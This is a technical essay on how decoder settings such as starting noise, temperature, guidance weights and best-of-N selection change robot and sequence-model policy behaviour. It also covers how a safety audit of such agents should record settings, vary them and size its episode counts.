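A program can choose starting noise that leads to a good chunk, instead of generating several chunks and discarding most of them. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) train a small network to do this. It receives the observation and outputs the starting noise, the frozen policy turns the noise into a chunk, and the robot executes the chunk. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the small network according to the reward.

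This makes the starting noise a control input. The policy has to use a sampler that adds no further noise, so that the same starting noise always produces the same action in a given situation. The method needs only the ability to supply noise and receive actions, without access to the policy's weights.

In ten simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, the frozen policies succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time with random noise. Steering raised the success rate to 93% in a task with a single cube and 88% in one with several kinds of object, but two other tasks stayed at 0%. A frozen policy's low success rate with random noise therefore does not reliably predict how well it could do with deliberately chosen noise.

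Steering works only when different noise produces usefully different actions. If all the demonstrations did nearly the same thing, many noise values lead to the same chunk of actions, leaving little to choose from. The small network also has to learn from experience, so the method takes more than changing a setting.

### What the physical trials add

In simulation, researchers can start every decoder from the same state, set the delay exactly and run hundreds of episodes, which makes it easier to see why one decoder does better. Only physical trials can establish that the gain holds with real cameras, contact and computer delays, but most are too small to measure it precisely. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

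The following trials used physical robots and left the policy's weights unchanged.

| Decoder change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen starting noise | Putting a cube in a bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| Chosen starting noise | Turning on a toaster | 5/20 | 18/20 |
| Chosen starting noise | Putting a spoon on a plate | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Verifier, best of two | Three tasks combined | 67/150 | 101/150 |
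| MG-Select | Two tasks with unfamiliar objects | 17/32 | 23/32 |

The gains for the cube, the toaster and the verifier are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but those for the spoon and MG-Select could plausibly be. Jang and colleagues also report an increase from 37.5% to 47.9% on familiar objects, but that comparison includes the effect of their extra training.

Wagenmaker and colleagues improved performance on the toaster task after 80 episodes of practice with π0, a large general-purpose policy. The cube task took about 40 episodes with a smaller policy. Choosing the noise can therefore greatly change what a frozen policy does on a real robot, but three tasks are too few to show how often this would work.

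The verifier helped most with placing a soft toy on a plate, where success rose from 64% to 94%. With a single sample, the robot sometimes closed its gripper before reaching the toy, whereas with the verifier it kept approaching before closing the gripper. The gain on a drawer task, from 38% to 52%, could be due to chance. Choosing between two samples can at most double the probability of any chunk at one replan, but these episodes allowed up to 75 replans, so small changes could add up.

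Liu and colleagues tested reactions to moving objects in physical trials. In one task, a robot had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along by a string. Bidirectional Decoding succeeded about twice as often as any of the alternatives. This supports the finding from simulation that a robot can react quickly without changing plans at random, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because each method was tested in only 20 episodes.

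None of the physical trials settles whether deterministic output is better than sampling. Wang and colleagues used only the median on their real robot and compared it with a separately trained policy, so their gain from 58.5% to 75.0% can't be attributed to the decoder alone. Chen's tests were all in simulation.

Delay is also harder to control outside simulation. Hsieh and colleagues had their robot request each new chunk two actions before it finished the old one, to hide network delay, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining delay came from each part of the system. The same decoder on a slower computer would deliver its chunks later, and Chen's simulations suggest that this alone could lower the success rate.

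## What an audit of a sequence-model agent has to record and vary

An audit is a test by someone who needs to know how an agent will behave in use, such as a regulator, a customer or the developer's own safety team. The auditor has to know which decoder the agent runs and how it would behave with others. It is often hard to tell from published papers even which decoder an agent runs.

### Where five papers put their decoding settings

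The table compares three early papers on sequence-model agents with two recent ones on robot policies. All five explain their decoding method in the main text, but most of the numbers are elsewhere.

| Agent or method | Main text | Appendix | Not in the paper | Reason given for the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | How the search works | Beam width, horizon, cutoffs | Smaller settings for some tasks (code only) | None |
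| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | κ = 10, in a footnote | Temperature, cutoffs | Whether the tilt or the cutoff comes first | Highest score (cutoff) |
| Decision Diffuser | Guidance formula, allowed range of the noise factor | Noise factor of 0.5, guidance weights from 1.2 to 1.8 | Which weight goes with which task | Highest return (noise factor) |
| π∗0.6 | Guidance weight of 1 by default | Weights of 1.5 to 2.5 "where useful" | Which runs used a higher weight | Avoiding aggressive movements |
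| SCALE | Formula for the temperature | Constants in the formula, which tokens to sample | – | Success on LIBERO-Long |

An appendix is a reasonable place for such details, but a reader who works only from the main description can end up with a different agent. For example, Lee and colleagues' pseudocode for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer leaves out the cutoff. Ajay and colleagues list the guidance weight as an input to Decision Diffuser's algorithm but omit the noise factor, which later lines use. They also give four guidance weights and say the choice varies by task, so anyone trying to reproduce one of their scores has four values to try.

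A standard list of settings would not include which tokens of an action are sampled. Choi and colleagues, who developed SCALE for robot policies, sample all seven tokens of each OpenVLA action. With π0-FAST, they sample only the first five tokens, which describe the broad shape of a movement. Two teams could therefore report the same temperature for π0-FAST but run different agents, if one sampled only those five tokens and the other sampled every token.

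When the papers give a reason for a setting, it is usually performance. Ajay and colleagues compared noise factors on a Hopper dataset that is also in their main results. Choi and colleagues likewise tuned and tested on LIBERO-Long, though they kept the same constants for every other benchmark and for the physical robot.

Tuning for performance makes sense in a paper about performance. But the highest-scoring settings may not cause the fewest accidents, and the next user may choose settings for speed instead.

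### What reporting rules ask for

The paper by Lee and colleagues includes the 2022 checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Lee and colleagues answered yes to the questions on whether they had specified "all the training details" and supplied the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. None of the checklist's questions covers the settings that an agent uses when it acts, although full instructions for reproducing a result should include them.

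NeurIPS has since changed the checklist's wording to ask for training and test details. The checklist covers sequence-model agents of every kind, including game-playing agents and robots as well as language models. But authors decide which details matter, so a team could answer yes in good faith without stating the order of two operations.

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on language models and other general-purpose models. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to test them with strong elicitation, a serious effort to bring out what a model can do. The adjustments it mentions include test-time compute, the amount of computation a model uses when it runs. That would include beam width and the number of samples. Temperature fits less well, because raising it takes no extra computation.

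A network that only plays Atari games or folds laundry would normally fall outside the code, because it isn't a general-purpose model. The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026, but its title limits it to language models. Neither document helps much in deciding which settings of a diffusion planner to record.

### What an audit is a test of

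The distribution of an agent's actions a in a situation s can be written as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = D_\lambda\big[\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, c)\,\big](a),$$

where θ stands for the weights, c for the conditioning and $D_\lambda$ for a decoder with settings λ. An auditor who runs the agent observes actions from π. Nobody can run the weights without a decoder, since even a program that always takes the likeliest action is using one.

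A claim such as "this network crashes the robot in 2% of runs" is incomplete without the conditioning and decoder settings used in those runs. In the chess tournaments described earlier, versions of a network that were within about 30 rating points of each other under greedy play were up to about 670 points apart under sampling. An audit should therefore test the weights, conditioning and decoder together as one system.

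If the record includes a setting such as the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's κ, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether it belongs to the conditioning or the decoder.

With a token-by-token model, though not with a denoising model, an auditor can check how much probability the network gives to a dangerous action before any decoder changes it. This check is useful, but it still depends partly on the decoder, because the auditor usually finds situations to check by running the agent, and a different decoder would lead the agent into different ones.

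### Objections to testing several decoders

An audit has to vary the decoder settings even though some agents barely respond to them. In the temperature and truncation tests by Choi and colleagues, OpenVLA barely responded but π0-FAST was sensitive, and nobody could have known which policy was sensitive without testing both.

The same study shows how an assumption that the choice of decoder matters little can carry over from simulation to physical trials. Choi and colleagues compared SCALE only with greedy decoding on a physical robot, on the grounds that the other decoders had performed similarly in simulation. That was true of OpenVLA but not of π0-FAST on LIBERO, and the physical trials included both policies.

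If success changes little across a sweep of decoders, later audits of that agent can reasonably use fewer decoders to measure it. They still have to check separately for rare accidents, which an average success rate can hide.

If a robot is sold as a sealed product and its customers will only ever run one decoder, it is reasonable to spend most of the audit on that decoder. This doesn't apply to weights that anyone can download, such as those of OpenVLA, the Trajectory Transformer and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, because each user picks a decoder.

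Sealed products also receive updates. An engineer might reduce the number of denoising steps to make a robot react faster, or raise the guidance weight to make it work faster, without changing the model's weights. A rule that requires a new audit only when the model's weights change would miss both updates. The simplest remedy is to give each decoder configuration its own version number and repeat at least part of the audit when that number changes.

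A fixed decoding rule can produce different behaviour outside the test environment. SCALE's rule raises the temperature only when the network's uncertainty is high, so an audit in familiar scenes would test mostly near-greedy behaviour. In an unfamiliar kitchen, where uncertainty is probably higher, the same rule would sample much more randomly.

The remaining objection is that testing every combination of settings would take too long. A decoder with five settings, each with five possible values, has 3,125 combinations, and running 300 episodes of each would make 937,500 episodes. In tests by Choi and colleagues, OpenVLA took about 13 hours to run 500 episodes of LIBERO-Long on one graphics processor. At that speed, the full set would take nearly three years.

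Changing one setting at a time takes far less computation. It requires the deployed decoder plus four alternatives for each of the five settings, or 21 decoders. With 300 episodes each, this takes about a week on the same processor. An auditor can't test every combination this way, but can state which range the results cover. The first values to try are those people are likely to use, such as the defaults in the released code, the settings in the paper and the faster settings that later users have adopted.

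An audit on a physical robot needs a smaller test plan. Amin and colleagues allow π∗0.6 up to 200 seconds to make an espresso, so 300 attempts could take almost 17 hours of robot time, plus time to reset the machine and clean up. An auditor could use simulation to find the decoders that look most dangerous, then test only those and the deployed one on the robot.

### A procedure for the audit

1. Record every decoder setting, the conditioning and the random seeds.
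2. Test the deployed decoder first, and give it the most episodes.
3. Change one setting at a time, with the conditioning and the starting situations fixed.
4. Take the settings that made a difference and test them with several prompts, goals or target returns.
5. Report how widely the results vary and how often each kind of failure occurs, as well as the average.

The record for the first step should be complete enough for another team to rebuild the agent.

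| Part of the decoder | What to record |
|---|---|
| Changes to probabilities | Temperature, cutoffs, the order of the two, and which tokens they apply to |
| Search and selection | Beam width, horizon, number of candidates, and the version of the model that scores them |
| Denoising | Starting noise, number of steps, amount of fresh noise, guidance weight |
| Execution | Number of actions per chunk, delay, type of computer |
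| Randomness | One seed for the decoder and another for the environment |

One agent can need several entries in the same row. π∗0.6 first uses a token decoder to write a short description of its next sub-task, such as picking up the coffee cup, and then uses a denoising sampler to generate the movement by flow matching. The record needs the settings of both. A change to the decoder's settings could change the description and send the arm to a different object.

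An audit should record delay because it depends on other settings. In a timing test by Choi and colleagues, generating 16 candidate actions took OpenVLA 15.9 times as long as generating one, and π0-FAST 3.2 times as long. A simulator that pauses while the network computes would hide this delay.

Using separate seeds for the starting situation and the sampling lets an auditor repeat the same situation with different samples, or keep the same seed and change the decoder. Seeds alone may not reproduce a run on another type of computer, because small rounding differences can change which action the program selects. The auditor should also save the actions and, for token models, their probabilities.

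Saved probabilities can do more than help with reproduction. If the agent ran under decoder q, one can estimate how it would have done under decoder q′ by giving each run the weight

$$\prod_t \frac{q'(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action in situation $s_t$ at step t. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the probability of a harmful action from 2% to 0.04%. One such action in a run at T = 1 would therefore reduce the run's weight to about a fiftieth. This allows some decoders to be compared without new runs, but only if q gave a nonzero probability to every action that q′ might take. Logs from greedy runs are therefore of no use for estimating what sampling would do. In long runs the weights also become erratic, with a few runs counting for almost everything.

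#### Comparing decoders on the same situations

Using the same starting situations for every decoder helps the one-at-a-time sweep detect smaller differences. Suppose decoder A succeeds in 240 of 300 episodes and decoder B in 225. If they faced different situations, a gap of this size could easily be chance. But suppose they faced the same 300 situations, and A alone succeeded in 20 and B alone in 5. If the decoders were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

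The comparison also identifies the 25 situations in which the decoder changed the outcome, so the auditor can watch those runs. With a sampling decoder, one run per situation isn't enough to identify them, because a second run from the same start might end differently. Repeating each situation a few times would separate the decoder's effect from chance.

When an auditor compares 21 decoders, the one that looks worst usually does so partly by chance. Before reporting it as dangerous, the auditor should run it again on new episodes and use only the new result.

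#### Crossing the decoder with the conditioning

A one-at-a-time sweep uses fixed conditioning, so it can't detect a decoder that is harmless with one instruction and harmful with another. In the SIMPLER tests with π0-FAST, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at T = 1 changed the average success rate by only one percentage point. The individual tasks changed much more:

| Instruction | Greedy | T = 1 |
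|---|---|---|
| Put the spoon on the towel | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| Put the carrot on the plate | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Stack the green block on the yellow one | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 16.7% | 16.7% |

With 24 episodes per task in each run, the two declines could be due to chance, and the evidence for the spoon is borderline. The tasks also differ in both objects and instructions, so an auditor could test the interaction more cleanly by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the instruction.

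This step is particularly important with guidance, because the guidance weight multiplies the difference that the condition makes to the network's prediction. A high weight therefore has little effect when the instruction barely changes the prediction. An auditor who tested high weights only with mild instructions could conclude that they were safe and miss their effect with forceful instructions.

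Again, the audit does not need to test every combination. Running 300 episodes for each pairing of three decoders with four instructions gives 3,600 episodes, which would take about four days at OpenVLA's speed. The three decoders could be the deployed one and the two that changed behaviour most in the sweep.

#### Reporting more than the average

In Amin and colleagues' espresso task, an attempt fails if the robot runs out of time, spills the coffee or drops the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground beans). The success rate treats all three failures alike. They also report successes per hour, which helps measure speed but doesn't separate timeouts from spills either. They do say that most failures in their box-assembly task were timeouts, and an auditor would want that kind of breakdown for every decoder.

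Auditors should define the failure categories before the tests, so that nobody adjusts them to suit a result. For a robot arm, the categories might be no progress, timeout, wrong object, dropped object and collision. For an agent that earns a return, the report should include the worst results as well as the mean. An agent that always scores 50 has the same mean as one that scores 0 or 100 with equal probability, but a user who can't accept a zero should choose the first.

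It also matters whether the runs come from one trained network or several. Janner and colleagues spread their 15 runs per dataset over five separately trained networks. That is a sensible way to judge a training method, which should work every time it is used. But an auditor usually has one network to judge, and this design gives each network only three runs, far too few to measure how much its behaviour varies from one sample to the next.

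### What greedy tests and sampling tests miss

Testing an agent only with greedy decoding hides every action except the most probable one. If a driving agent gives braking a probability of 60% and swerving into traffic 40%, it will always brake in a greedy test. When a user samples from the same network at T = 1, it will swerve in about two runs out of five.

In a simulator without randomness, greedy decoding produces the same run every time from the same start, so an audit has to vary the starting situations.

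An audit that only samples can miss something a greedy agent does every time, even though sampling can reach any action. Suppose an accident happens only if the agent takes its most probable action at each of 20 consecutive steps, and each of those actions has a probability of 70%. A sampling agent follows that route in 0.7²⁰ of its runs, or about 0.08%. An audit of 300 sampled episodes would have a 79% chance of missing the accident. A user who switched the agent to greedy decoding would see it on every run from that start.

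Choi and colleagues show a different failure of greedy decoding in a trial on a physical robot. π0-FAST moved an object along the direct path and hit a bowl. With SCALE, the arm took a higher path and cleared it. The researchers selected this single example, so it doesn't establish how often greedy decoding causes collisions.

Running both tests still does not cover decoders that select by score. In the earlier example of a flawed scorer, best-of-128 selection usually took an action that plain sampling took 1% of the time and greedy decoding never took. If a user might add search, guidance or best-of-N selection, the audit has to test them with the scoring model the user is likely to have.

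### How many episodes an audit needs

If an agent fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An auditor who sees no failures in 300 episodes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 episodes without failing about one time in twenty.

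| Episodes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first two rows correspond to the number of runs per dataset in the Trajectory Transformer paper and per task in the physical trials of SCALE. Those numbers were adequate for their purpose, which was to find large differences in performance, but they were too small to rule out an accident rate of one in ten.

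A limit of 1% may not be low enough. A robot that does a task 1,000 times a month could stay within that limit and still fail ten times a month. One failure in the 300 episodes would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also depends on the test situations resembling those in which people will use the agent, and on the auditor noticing every failure.

Showing that one decoder is safer than another takes many more episodes than putting an upper limit on one decoder's accident rate. An auditor needs about 2,300 episodes with each decoder to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new decoder has doubled the accident rate from 1% to 2%, if the two are tested in different situations. At OpenVLA's speed, that is about 60 hours of computing per decoder. With only 300 episodes each, the auditor will usually miss such a doubling.

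The limit on the failure rate applies only to the decoder that produced the episodes. Suppose an auditor tests 21 decoders with 300 episodes each and sees no failures. The limit for any one decoder is 1%, rising to about 2% if the auditor wants 95% confidence that all 21 limits hold at once. Pooling the 6,300 episodes gives a limit of about 0.05%, but only on the average failure rate over the 21 decoders. That average would also be about 0.05% if 20 decoders never failed and the last failed in 1% of episodes.
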